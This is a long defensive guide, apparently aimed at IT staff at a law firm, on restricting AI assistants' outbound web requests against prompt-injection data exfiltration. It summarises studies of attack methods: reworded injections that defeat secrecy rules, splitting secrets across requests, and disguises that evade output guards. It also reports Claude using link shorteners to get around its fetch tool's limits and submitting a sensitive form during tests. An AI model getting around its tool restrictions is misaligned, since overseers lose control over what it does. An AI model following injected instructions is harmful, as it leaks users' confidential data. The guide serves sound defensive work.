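An administrator can write an empty host list into Claude Desktop's local configuration file, but the laptop's user can edit that file unless the administrator delivers the configuration through device management. For Claude Code, Anthropic calls the settings its servers deliver "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user on an unmanaged computer can bypass them without administrator rights. Some choices in the user's command-line environment, such as selecting a different model provider, also stop Claude Code from fetching the settings. A developer who changes provider for an unrelated reason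 can do this by accident.

User overrides matter even when employees mean well, because a deceived employee can lift a restriction. Anthropic's phishing exercise showed this when a colleague pasted in a harmful prompt. The assistant may also have the user's permissions. A command that runs outside a sandbox can usually change any file that the user can change, so text on a web page could lead the assistant to weaken its own restrictions. A policy file therefore needs protection from the user's account, even if the company trusts the user.

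The easiest way for users to bypass an administrator setting is to sign in with a personal account. Harmonic Security calls administrator switches "a suggestion, not a control" unless tenant restrictions block such accounts. Even those restrictions may leave gaps. According to Harmonic Security's guide, Anthropic documents that they cover the website and desktop application but does not mention mobile apps or the Chrome extension.

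### Settings that are hard to verify

The small programs that Anderson wanted are rare in this field. An assistant's effective policy may come from settings in a console, a device profile, a local file and several roles, and the rules for combining those settings can produce surprising results.

Claude Code can receive managed settings from Anthropic's servers and from the device. By default, it checks the servers first, uses the first source that supplies at least one policy setting, and mostly ignores the other. An owner who adds one minor setting in the console could therefore displace most of the rules the IT department installed on the laptops. Anthropic exempts a few settings, including the locks on sandbox allowlists, and lets companies choose to combine the sources instead. Codex combines its sources field by field, but a user who belongs to two groups gets only the first matching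 group's policy, even if the network restriction is in the second.

A typing error can also keep a setting from taking effect. The console editor warns about settings that do not match the expected format but still lets an owner save them. Claude Code then drops the invalid entries, or in some cases replaces them with a stricter value, and applies the rest. The command `claude doctor` shows whether the settings from Anthropic's servers loaded on a particular computer, which is better evidence that they are in effect than the text saved in the console.

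#### Roles that grow

On Claude's Enterprise plans, an administrator can use custom roles to grant features to groups of people. A role can include only selected capabilities, all generally available capabilities, or every capability, including those still in testing. According to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*, the two broader options add new capabilities automatically as they launch. Unless a role is limited to selected capabilities, its members could have a new browser or a new way to run code in the cloud by December, even if an administrator reviewed every item in the role in June.

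Administrators need to review even a role limited to selected capabilities when Anthropic splits an existing feature into several switches. For example, the "Computer access" switch covers requests to use a person's files, applications and browser from a phone or the web. If it is on for the organisation, existing roles that include chat or Cowork have it turned on, so that nobody loses access.

Roles also add together, and no role can take away what another grants. If a lawyer belongs to one group whose role has no web search and another whose role includes it, the lawyer has web search. An administrator can check this on the "View effective role" screen, which lists each capability a member has and the role that supplied it. The people who manage roles need checking too, since anyone with full permission over "Identity & Access" can expand their own access.

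### The case for using these settings

Turning a tool off for a whole organisation has a deterministic result and is still one of the best first steps, particularly when the vendor enforces the setting on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT cannot search the web when a workspace has web search turned off, even if the user asks it to or selects search manually. Text on a hostile page cannot override this setting. An instruction such as "do not search the web" gives much weaker protection, because the model still has the tool and might use it.

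In Claude Code, a rule that denies an entire tool similarly removes it from the list the model receives, and the program, rather than the model, enforces the rule. Settings can also limit a tool without removing it. In Codex, an administrator can restrict web search to cached results, and the restriction holds even in sessions where commands otherwise have full access to the computer.

These settings take little effort. An owner can turn off an unused browser in a minute, whereas someone has to install a proxy, maintain it and investigate the requests it blocks. Removing a tool also leaves the company with one less route to test and monitor. On Claude's Enterprise plans, no role can restore a feature that an owner has turned off for the organisation, which avoids most of the complications of combining roles.

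Vendors have also made some failures safer. Harmonic Security reports that since late August 2026, Claude has treated unreadable managed values for MCP servers and desktop extensions as restrictions instead of ignoring them. An unreadable managed settings file now stops Claude Code sessions from starting.

Server-side removal does not fully pass the reference monitor test, because a customer cannot inspect the vendor's program and has to rely on documentation and outside tests. Removal is a good way to reduce the number of routes, but it does not protect those that remain, which need limits that cover their actual connections.

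### Preference, policy default or enforced boundary

The failures above suggest three categories of restriction. A preference is a restriction that users can lift for themselves. A policy default is a value that the company or vendor chooses but that may not apply in every session. An enforced boundary refuses every prohibited request on its route, whatever the user, the model or a web page does, and blocks all requests on that route if the check cannot run.

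Control of a list can pass from members to their organisation. In Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, members can by default edit the list of domains that their analysis code may contact. If the organisation takes over the list, Anthropic sets aside the domains that members added and makes their settings read-only. Neither members nor the organisation can change a separate list of blocked destinations, such as anonymous file-upload services.

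An administrator can classify a setting by asking:

1. Can the person it restricts, or a program with that person's permissions, change it, even for one chat?
2. Does it refuse everything it does not list, or does it only grant permission?
3. What happens if the value is missing, empty or invalid?
4. What happens if the sandbox cannot start or the policy cannot load?
5. Does a change reach sessions that are already running?
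6. Can new features or roles widen access without anyone changing the setting?
7. Can another tool reach the same host?

If the answer to question 1 is "yes", the setting is a preference. If the answer is "no" but a problem covered by questions 2 to 6 could let a request through, the setting is a policy default. For an enforced boundary, the answer to question 7 determines whether it covers the host itself or only one way of reaching it. An unknown answer counts as a failure until it is tested.

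The law firm's partners want to keep web search but ask lawyers to turn it off in chats about client files. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*, any member can switch search back on in a chat. The partners' rule is therefore a preference, and the inventory should still show search as open. If the owner turned search off for everyone, the restriction would be enforced, but the built-in browser could still open the same pages.

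The firm has not set the device management key for desktop extensions. Harmonic Security reports that extensions do not load unless the managed configuration explicitly allows them, so this route is probably closed. However, that depends on Anthropic's default, which could change as the Chrome extension's did. Setting the key to false would protect the firm from such a change, provided that lawyers cannot alter the managed configuration.

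"Allow network egress" is off, and only someone with an owner's authority can turn it on. According to Harmonic Security, a mandatory proxy outside the sandbox enforces the setting, and code inside the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass it. If a test confirms this, the setting is an enforced boundary for code in sessions that began after the firm turned access off, so the IT manager should end any older sessions. The other items in the inventory need their own limits.

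## Choosing where to enforce a limit on outbound requests

A limit on outbound requests can act at four points. The model can decline to call the tool, or the program that runs the tool can refuse to send the request. A sandbox or proxy can block the connection, as can the firewall at the edge of the company's network (the perimeter). These points differ in what information a check can use and who can change the check.

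| Layer | What a check can inspect | What it lacks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: training, system prompt, classifiers | The text of the conversation, including web pages and private data | A reliable way to tell the user's instructions from a stranger's | The vendor; the customer for its own system prompts |
| Program that runs the tool | The tool's name and inputs, including the full address before encryption | Connections that a shell command or a page's script opens later | The vendor for hosted tools; the customer for tools it runs itself |
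| Sandbox or proxy | Every connection from the code inside, whichever program opens it | The purpose of a request; the path and query unless the proxy decrypts traffic | Whoever administers it |
| Perimeter | Connections from devices on the company's network | Provider-side requests; whether a person or an assistant made a request | The company's network staff |

A system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. A classifier is a separate model that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious.

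### How model-level defences compare with address checks

Lan and colleagues compared several of these limits using their test assistant, which leaked data while summarising a page. They hid instructions in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times with a small, 7-billion-parameter model. The assistant contacted the collecting server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the paper's summary gives about 0.89). A check on the final answer would have missed 95% of the successful attacks. The assistant never contacted the server in another 120 runs with harmless pages, which confirms that the hidden instructions caused the requests.

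The researchers then added one defence at a time to the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Assistant attempted the request | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt forbidding instructions from web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Host allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious hosts and words in the address | 83% | 0% |

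With the allowlist, the model obeyed the hidden instructions every time, but no request got through. Lan and colleagues call the allowlist and the address filter network-layer defences, although their program applied both when it ran the tool. The allowlist was bound to block the requests because the collecting server was not on it. The experiment does not show whether it would stop an attacker who could receive data through a permitted host. The address filter was tested under easier conditions than a real attack would present, because it looked for words like the one in the test server's address.

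Two filters that inspected the content of requests also let nothing out, but their results are harder to interpret. One looked for words such as "password", and the other for strings as random as an access key. The assistant attempted the request in only 23% of runs with the word filter and in none with the randomness filter, so the second result is little evidence of how well that filter works. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but their description of the filter doesn't mention any way the model could have known about it.

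#### Data split over several requests

Splitting the secret makes content filters less useful because each request then carries only four characters and can pass for routine usage data. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The attack also became less reliable, with the assistant contacting the server in an average of about 77% of runs across the configurations when the secret was split and 99% when it was whole. The paper reports a leak rate of 15.8% for the first three requests combined, but under its own definition this rate can't be lower than the rate for the first request alone, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

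A host allowlist should block all four pieces, since they go to the same unlisted server, but the researchers did not include split data in their comparison of defences.

The experiment favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the model's context, the system prompt said little beyond how to call tools, and there were no other safeguards. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested only one model. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial assistant. The comparison between defences is more useful, because a program that checks the destination does not depend on how well the model resists the attack.

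### How wording changes a model's refusals

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested six models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and four small open models. They gave each model an invented secret, told it to protect the secret, and had it read a page designed to extract it. The tools only recorded the model's requests, so nothing left the computer. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the model leaked the secret after reading the hostile page but not after reading a clean version of it.

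GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten openly worded types of attack. When the researchers kept the goal but presented the leak as a routine technical step or made the destination look trustworthy, GPT-4o leaked in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with two of the wordings. Five of the six models leaked much more often after the rewording. Mistral 7B was the exception, and its leak rate rose only from 26% to 27.5%.

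These percentages depend heavily on the wordings the researchers chose. Five paraphrases of one successful attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker can keep the best attempt, so Rahman and Kim also estimated the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen paraphrases would work. It was about 96%. Inventing an attack was much harder than rewording one, as thirteen new pages built around other ideas produced no leaks in 130 trials.

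The secrecy rule in the prompt made little difference. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o leaked in 31.9% of reworded attacks with the rule and 38.1% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. With a broader rule against sending the secret "in any form", it leaked in none of 120 trials. When the researchers removed that phrase and kept a list of specific forbidden actions, it leaked in 39 of 80. A company that relies on its system prompt would therefore have to anticipate how attackers phrase their instructions.

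A separate classifier did better than the model doing the task. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones, but its prompt described the attacks it had to find, so its 100% detection rate is an upper bound. Additional training was less effective. A model trained with SecAlign, a published method for teaching models to resist injection, resisted a standard attack in all 20 trials but leaked data in 32.5% of trials with reworded attacks.

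The pages that worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt was responsible. A company that builds its own assistant on a vendor's model should not assume it has the same protection as the vendor's finished product.

#### Figures for newer models

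The models in both experiments are well behind current ones. Vendors publish newer test results in system cards, the reports that accompany their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August 2026 update for three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time on Sol. Indirect attacks, the kind that matters for a web fetch, are hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material from tools. They succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, so they do not give the chance of a leak at a particular company.

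Results from a single attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in an outside benchmark. When the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted after each failure, the rate was 5–6%. Those figures are now out of date, so an administrator choosing a model should read the current system card. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has its own section on prompt injection in agents.

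A model's resistance to attack also varies with the tool it uses. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the same kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. A law firm could not use the coding result to justify letting the same model operate a browser.

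Better models still reduce the number of attacks that reach the next layer. The model is also the only layer that might detect a page written to distort a contract summary if the attack sends nothing out.

### Why the user's intent cannot decide

Anthropic's phishing exercise showed that a defence relying on the user's intent fails when the user has been deceived. Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs, and Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done so too.

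Enforcing the limit at a different layer would not help if that layer used the same test. A program that permits any address in the user's message would permit the attacker's address, because it was in that message. A rule that refuses every host outside an approved list does not depend on who typed the address.

The source of a prompt can also change as people copy it. When the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. An agent might now come across the prompt, which originally came from a user, while doing something else. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

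An assistant can make unwanted requests even when pursuing a sincere user's goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. It reports minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

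### Checks in the program that runs the tool

The program that runs a fetch receives the full address before encryption hides the path and query. It may also have a record of whether the address came from the user, a search result or the model itself. When the provider runs the fetch, this program is usually the last point where anyone can block the request, but the customer can use only the limits the provider offers.

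The program's checks matter as much as its location. Rahman and Kim built a guard that searched outgoing data for the secret, then asked GPT-4o to disguise the secret in different ways. The model leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials without the guard and in 50% with it. An improved guard that could undo those disguises stopped them all. The researchers then tried three disguises it had not been written to undo, and one of them got past it every time.

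A check on the destination avoids this problem because it does not need to recognise the secret, but it also blocks legitimate requests to hosts that aren't on the allowlist. For assistants that must be able to contact any site, Rahman and Kim suggest marking a secret when it enters the system and blocking any output derived from it. A customer can't add this to a hosted product because it requires access to the product's internal data flow.

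The tests gave the model only one chance to act, which limits their results for all these checks. A real assistant can try another route after a refusal, or send a secret in pieces. A program that checks each request separately may not detect the pattern.

The program can also be attacked before any check begins. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, the program read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could include an attacker's command. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running anything in the project's configuration.

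### Checks in the sandbox and at the perimeter

A sandbox with network limits covers connections that a tool program cannot predict. For example, a shell command may start a second program that contacts a server not named in the command. If all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a check, the check applies regardless of which program opened the connection.

The check needs to be outside the control of the code it limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead it to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Cowork avoided this by running the entire agent inside a virtual machine, where no outside process could grant an exception. Two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside its operating system, so they would still work even if Claude gained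 full control of that system.

That design made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program that drives the model out of the machine and left code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the laptop. The machine's network limits now apply only to the code. An administrator therefore needs to know whether a product has a sandbox and which parts of the product run inside it.

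A firewall or company web proxy at the network perimeter can block some connections that the sandbox does not cover, since it can refuse those from the browser, local MCP servers and the virtual machine. Neither the AI vendor nor a laptop's user can change its rules. It cannot block requests made from the provider's servers, or those from laptops on home connections unless the company routes their traffic through its own network.

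A perimeter rule may also be too broad. When Claude uses a lawyer's browser, the firewall cannot easily distinguish its requests from the lawyer's own. Blocking every unlisted site to limit Claude would also stop the lawyer from doing ordinary research. Security software on the laptop can often identify the program behind a connection, but it cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve later, but these do not provide live monitoring.

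### A rule for the law firm's routes

The law firm can assign each route to the layer closest to the internet that meets these conditions:

1. Every request on the route passes through it.
2. It has the information that the rule needs, such as the host or the full address.
3. Neither the user nor the assistant can change it.

If the AI vendor operates that layer, the firm has to use the vendor's setting and test it. If no layer meets the conditions, the route stays open, and the firm should keep client files out of any session that can use that route. The model is never the assigned layer, because the text it reads can influence its decisions. Its resistance to that influence is an extra protection on every route.

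Applied to the firm's inventory, the rule gives these results:

| Route | Assigned layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code in chat | Anthropic's sandbox | The code runs on Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Code in Cowork | Virtual machine's network limits, with the perimeter as a second check | The limits apply wherever the laptop is |
| Web search and image results | Anthropic's program | The firm can only turn the tool on or off |
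| Web fetch in chat | Anthropic's program | It receives the full address, and the firm's firewall sees nothing |
| Web fetch in Cowork | None until tested | The documentation conflicts on where the request starts |
| Built-in browser, Claude in Chrome and computer use | Perimeter, for any that the firm keeps | Pages and links can open further connections |
| Document store connector | Anthropic's program | The calls start on Anthropic's servers |
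| Local MCP servers and desktop extensions | Perimeter, for any that the firm allows | They run outside the sandbox |
| Copilot web search | Microsoft's program | The queries start on Microsoft's servers |
| Copilot Cowork browser tasks | Perimeter | The requests start in Edge on the laptop |
| Images and links in answers | Perimeter for the reader's device; none for link previews | A messaging company's servers may request the preview |

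Code in Cowork is an exception to the rule of choosing the layer closest to the internet. The perimeter is closer, but it fails the first condition because a laptop on a home network may bypass it. The same problem affects every row assigned to the perimeter. The firm has to route laptops' traffic through its own proxy wherever lawyers work, or turn those tools off.

A host allowlist cannot separate harmless web searches from sensitive ones, because every query goes to the search engine. A check on the query's content would have to distinguish matters in which a company's name is confidential from those in which it is ordinary. Search is less useful to an attacker than fetch, because only the engine's operator receives the query. If even the operator should not see a name, such as that of a takeover target, the firm can reliably protect it only by turning search off or keeping the name out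 of the conversation.

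## Replacing live retrieval with a cache or an index

Before deciding how to limit live requests, an administrator can ask whether a group of users needs them. An assistant can answer many questions from copies of web pages that its provider collected earlier. A cache stores these copies, and an index is a searchable record of their contents. Live retrieval contacts a site or search engine while the user waits, but cached retrieval reads only what the provider already has.

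### How a cached answer reaches the user

Suppose the employee who wants to compare a supplier's page with a contract uses an assistant with cached retrieval:

1. Days before the question, the provider's crawler, a program that visits public web pages, downloads the supplier's page and stores a copy.
2. The employee asks for the comparison, and the model outputs a request for the page's address.
3. The provider's program looks up that address in the cache without contacting the supplier.
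4. The program adds the stored text to the conversation.
5. The model reads the contract and writes the comparison.

The supplier's log records the crawler's visit and nothing about the employee. If the page contains an instruction to request a second address with the contract price in it, the model might still follow it. The program would look for a stored page at that address, find none and return an error. A live fetch would have sent the price to the server at that address even if no such page existed. With a cache, the price reaches only the provider, which already has it in the conversation.

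Replacing live retrieval with a cache or an index works only if the crawler chooses its pages independently of what users ask. If the crawler fetched every address the model requested, any data in those addresses would still reach the destination server's log, a little later. OpenAI says the crawler that builds the index for its link checks has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.

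A cache also hides the assistant's choice of pages from websites. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) points out that private context, such as a user's questions and history, shapes which page an agent requests next, and that websites may be able to observe those requests. A series of visits to ordinary public pages could therefore reveal something about the user even if no address contained a secret. A check that compares each address with a public index would allow those visits.

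#### What happens when a page is missing

The protection disappears if the program fetches missing pages live. By default, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, serves both searches and page fetches on Amazon Bedrock from an index and cache inside its own service. If the cache has no copy of a page, the model may tell the user or answer from the information it has. The `bedrock-websearch:ExternalWebAccess` permission controls live access, so an administrator should check who holds it.

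The names of settings can mislead here too. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes four search modes in OpenAI's Codex: disabled, cached, indexed and live. The cached mode searches stored content and fetches no pages. The indexed mode fetches only pages that OpenAI's server approves, but it still sends live search queries. *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) warned in May that giving Codex full access to the computer silently changed its search from cached to live. The managed restriction to cached results prevents that change.

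### The October 2025 study of "web search" tools

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of an agent with two tools. One queried an internal knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional project, and the other retrieved text from websites. The researchers sent the agent to a blog page they controlled, with hidden instructions to look up the secret and send it to their server. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the server's log. They wrote 89 attack templates and used 12 versions of each, including the original, which made 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models.

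xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attacks. The next most vulnerable model, Inception's Mercury, leaked it in 29.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and several others had a rate of 0.0%. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its resistance. Disguised instructions were generally less effective because the models had more trouble following them.

The agent had no protection beyond the model's own training. Each attack ran only once, so an attacker who could retry might have done better. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

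Rall and colleagues call their tool a web search tool, but it could request any address, so it was a web fetch tool in the usual sense. A tool that only sent queries to a search engine could not have contacted their server. Neither could a cached fetch, since no crawler would have stored a page at an address containing the secret. The study therefore measured the danger of unrestricted live fetching and did not test whether search queries themselves leak data.

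### Lockdown Mode

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in Lockdown Mode uses only cached content, so no live requests leave the company's network. OpenAI announced the mode on February 13, 2026, for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans, and on June 4 began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

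The mode also removes features that depend on live access. It disables deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis or retrieve images from the web, and it may not display images in ordinary answers. Users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it cannot offer strong deterministic guarantees for the data.

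In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files, generate images, publish conversations by sharing them, and use ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. The model therefore still has access to private data. The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* that connectors on personal accounts can also still read data that ChatGPT has already synchronised.

Willison (2026) approves of the design because its limits are deterministic and do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could deceive. He also concludes that if customers need this mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that most users do not need the mode. At the wider release, OpenAI wrote in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder. In the current version, OpenAI calls it a known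 security risk.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and warns of remaining risk from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point found a way around the mode through another feature of the application. The cache had not failed, and OpenAI fixed the bypass on September 18, 2026.

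### Offline web search

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a configuration that gives a workspace cached search without the rest of Lockdown Mode, leaving most other features unchanged. It is available to certain enterprise, education, healthcare, teachers', regulated and federal workspaces. Some regulated workspaces have it by default. In others, OpenAI has to configure it, or an administrator assigns members to a Lockdown Mode role, which also applies the other restrictions.

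When a user supplies an address, ChatGPT can read the page only if the index or cache contains it. Otherwise the retrieval may fail, or ChatGPT may tell the user that it cannot retrieve the page. The user can then upload the document, paste the text, try another address or switch to live search if the workspace permits it.

OpenAI's promise about queries is weaker than its statement about browsing in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI says offline search is designed to "reduce the chance" of queries going to a live outside search provider, depending on the workspace's configuration. ChatGPT may not show users a label when offline search is on. A firm that needs its queries to stay within OpenAI should therefore ask OpenAI to confirm the exact configuration, then test it.

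### Harmful text in stored pages

A crawler copies whatever a public page contains, including instructions aimed at AI assistants. Vaughan rates the risk of prompt injection in Codex's cached mode as minimal because the content has been screened beforehand. But OpenAI warns that the indexed and cached pages used in offline search can contain malicious instructions or false or outdated information.

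Caching makes some attacks harder. The attacker cannot change the stored copy between one user's visit and the next, or tell from the site's log whether an assistant read the instructions. But after a website removes an attacker's text, an assistant may still read it in the cached copy, and OpenAI does not commit to refreshing a particular page by any deadline.

Cached retrieval also doesn't protect against text meant only to distort the answer, such as a page that presents a harmful contract clause as standard. A lawyer still has to check the answer against the source.

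### The search query as outbound data

An assistant with live search can disclose private facts through the queries it writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more queries for outside search providers. In its example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, and ChatGPT first searches for developments in that field, then for a particular drug by name. If memory is on, ChatGPT may add facts from earlier chats, so a question about nearby restaurants could become a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco because ChatGPT remembers the user's diet and city.

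For Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI may send queries to Microsoft's Bing under Microsoft's privacy policy. OpenAI removes account, device and session identifiers and the user's network address, but may share an approximate location. Healthcare workspaces do not use Bing. Removing the identifiers makes it harder to connect a query with a customer, but a query that includes a client's name still identifies the client.

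Queries can also reach parties other than the search engine. In late 2025, technicians found text resembling ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches led Google to list their pages. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that OpenAI did not directly confirm the problem but said it had fixed a corresponding error. According to TechSpot, the investigators traced the entries to a web address at the start of the queries. Google treated the parts of the address as search terms, so the owners of sites that ranked highly for those terms could see the prompts.

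#### What a series of queries can reveal

Harmless-looking queries can reveal private information in combination. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant working for a fictional company, Lee's Market. The assistant first searches twice for the company's growth in online traffic in 2020. After finding the figure in a private document, it includes "15%" in a query on another subject. Someone who sees all three queries can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

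The researchers built 1,001 tasks, most of which required an assistant to alternate between private company documents and public web pages. A second model saw only the assistant's web queries, in order, and tried to work out private facts from them. No web page contained hostile instructions. The researchers counted a leak if the second model got at least one private fact fully or partly right.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of tasks. A prompt describing the privacy risk lowered the rate to 25.5%, mainly by making the model search less. Training it only to answer more accurately raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because it sent more queries. Training it both to answer well and to avoid leaks reduced the rate to 6.5% and raised the share of tasks it answered completely from 48.7% to 58.1%. After this combined training, the model named the company in 16.8% of its queries,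 down from 42.9% before training.

These rates depend on how capable the observer is. On 100 of the tasks, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 52.0% of the original model's runs and 14.3% of the specially trained model's. The tasks covered only three fictional companies, and the researchers designed the tasks so that web queries would depend on private facts. The observer also saw every query for a task, whereas a real search provider may receive them mixed with other people's. The percentages are therefore closer to stress-test results than to estimates for an ordinary office.

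A company using a hosted assistant cannot retrain the model, so the training results offer it little immediate help. Some vendors check queries for their customers. In ChatGPT's deep research, OpenAI tries to detect searches that would pass information from the conversation to a third party, then blocks them or asks the user to confirm. A customer can also choose who receives the queries.

### Who receives a query in Claude Desktop

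Companies that run Claude Desktop with another cloud provider's model can choose between several search arrangements. Anthropic documents who handles the query in each:

| Arrangement | Where the query goes | Who receives it, besides the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-side search | The model provider's infrastructure | Depends on the provider's data terms |
| Built-in search with a hosted vendor | From the desktop application to Brave, Tavily or Exa | The chosen vendor |
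| Built-in search with the company's own server | From the desktop application to an address the company sets | The company, and any outside engine its server uses |
| Remote search connector | To an MCP server | The server's operator, and any engine it uses |

The model's host receives every query because the model writes it. Anthropic does not receive the query if the model runs on Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock. A self-hosted index therefore reduces the number of outside companies that see a query but does not hide it from the model's host. The index also has to be inside the company's network, because a company server that forwards queries to a public search engine still discloses them.

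The company's own server receives each search as a short message containing the search terms and must answer within 15 seconds. Claude Desktop uses at most ten results and shortens each extract to 600 characters, so the model needs another way to read whole pages. The company can route web fetch through its own MCP server, which returns stored copies. If that server is unavailable, the fetch fails, and Claude Desktop does not contact the page directly. For older versions that do not support this arrangement, Anthropic advises also adding `WebFetch` to the list of disabled tools.

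Administrators can also record the query text in Anthropic's session logs by adding `toolDetails` to the content that the logs capture. The logs then contain the same sensitive names as the queries and need similar protection.

### What users lose

Stale pages are the most serious drawback for a law firm, because an old copy of a court's rules can look just like the current version. OpenAI warns that its offline results may not include the date it stored a page. It advises against using them to prove what a page said at a particular time and recommends an official source or archived record instead.

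The index may lack pages that are new or rarely visited, or whose sites block crawlers, require a sign-in or load text through scripts. These gaps affect specialists more than casual users, since a small tribunal's website is less likely to be indexed than a national newspaper's. A self-hosted index can fill such gaps, but someone at the company has to decide what to collect and how often to update it.

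People who lose features may turn to less controlled tools. A lawyer who cannot use deep research at work might use it through a personal account and upload a client's file there. The firm should therefore find out which features a group relies on before removing any.

### Two groups in the law firm

The firm's deal lawyers work on confidential takeovers, where even a search for a target's name could be damaging. They do not need an assistant that makes live requests, because they mostly consult statutes, company filings and standard contract terms, and they can check anything recent themselves.

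Claude's web search switch does not offer these users a cached mode. The firm can start by removing web search from their role, which also removes fetch in chat, and turning off Claude's browsers. It should keep their client files out of Cowork until it has tested whether fetch is still available there. The firm also needs to address Copilot, whose web search could still send the target's name to Bing.

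If the deal lawyers miss public sources, the firm could give them ChatGPT with a Lockdown Mode role or run Claude Desktop with a self-hosted index. Either way, the model provider would still see the target's name, but a separate search company would not have to. Lockdown Mode is more practical for a firm of 200 people because OpenAI maintains the index. The firm would have to enable only the apps these lawyers need and add ChatGPT's other routes to its inventory.

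The litigators need current court pages because hearing times can change on the day and missing a new filing deadline could lose a case. To check a single deadline, a litigator can open the court's page in an ordinary browser and upload a copy, so the assistant makes no live request. That would be too slow for someone who checks several courts every morning. The firm should keep live search for this group, but only in sessions that cannot read client files. Before relying on a date the assistant finds, a litigator should confirm it on the court's own website.

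## Restricting the exact addresses that may be fetched

The law firm's litigators need an assistant that opens live pages. A URL check makes this safer by allowing a fetch only if the exact address came from an approved source. Approving hosts is less strict, because the model could still add a client's name to the end of an address on a permitted site.

Anthropic and OpenAI both check exact addresses. Anthropic's program looks for the address in the conversation, while OpenAI's looks for it in an index of public pages.

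### Anthropic's check

Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its developer documentation, gives the rule as it stood in November 2026. When Claude asks for a page, the program does the following, though not necessarily in this order:

1. It refuses the address if it is malformed, does not use HTTP or HTTPS, or is longer than 250 characters.
2. It looks for the address in the user's messages, in results from tools that the customer's application runs, and in earlier results from web search and web fetch.
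3. If the address is in none of those places, it returns the error `url_not_in_prior_context` and sends no request.
4. If the address seems to contain a password or access key, it refuses unless that credential also appears in the system prompt or in the text of a user message.
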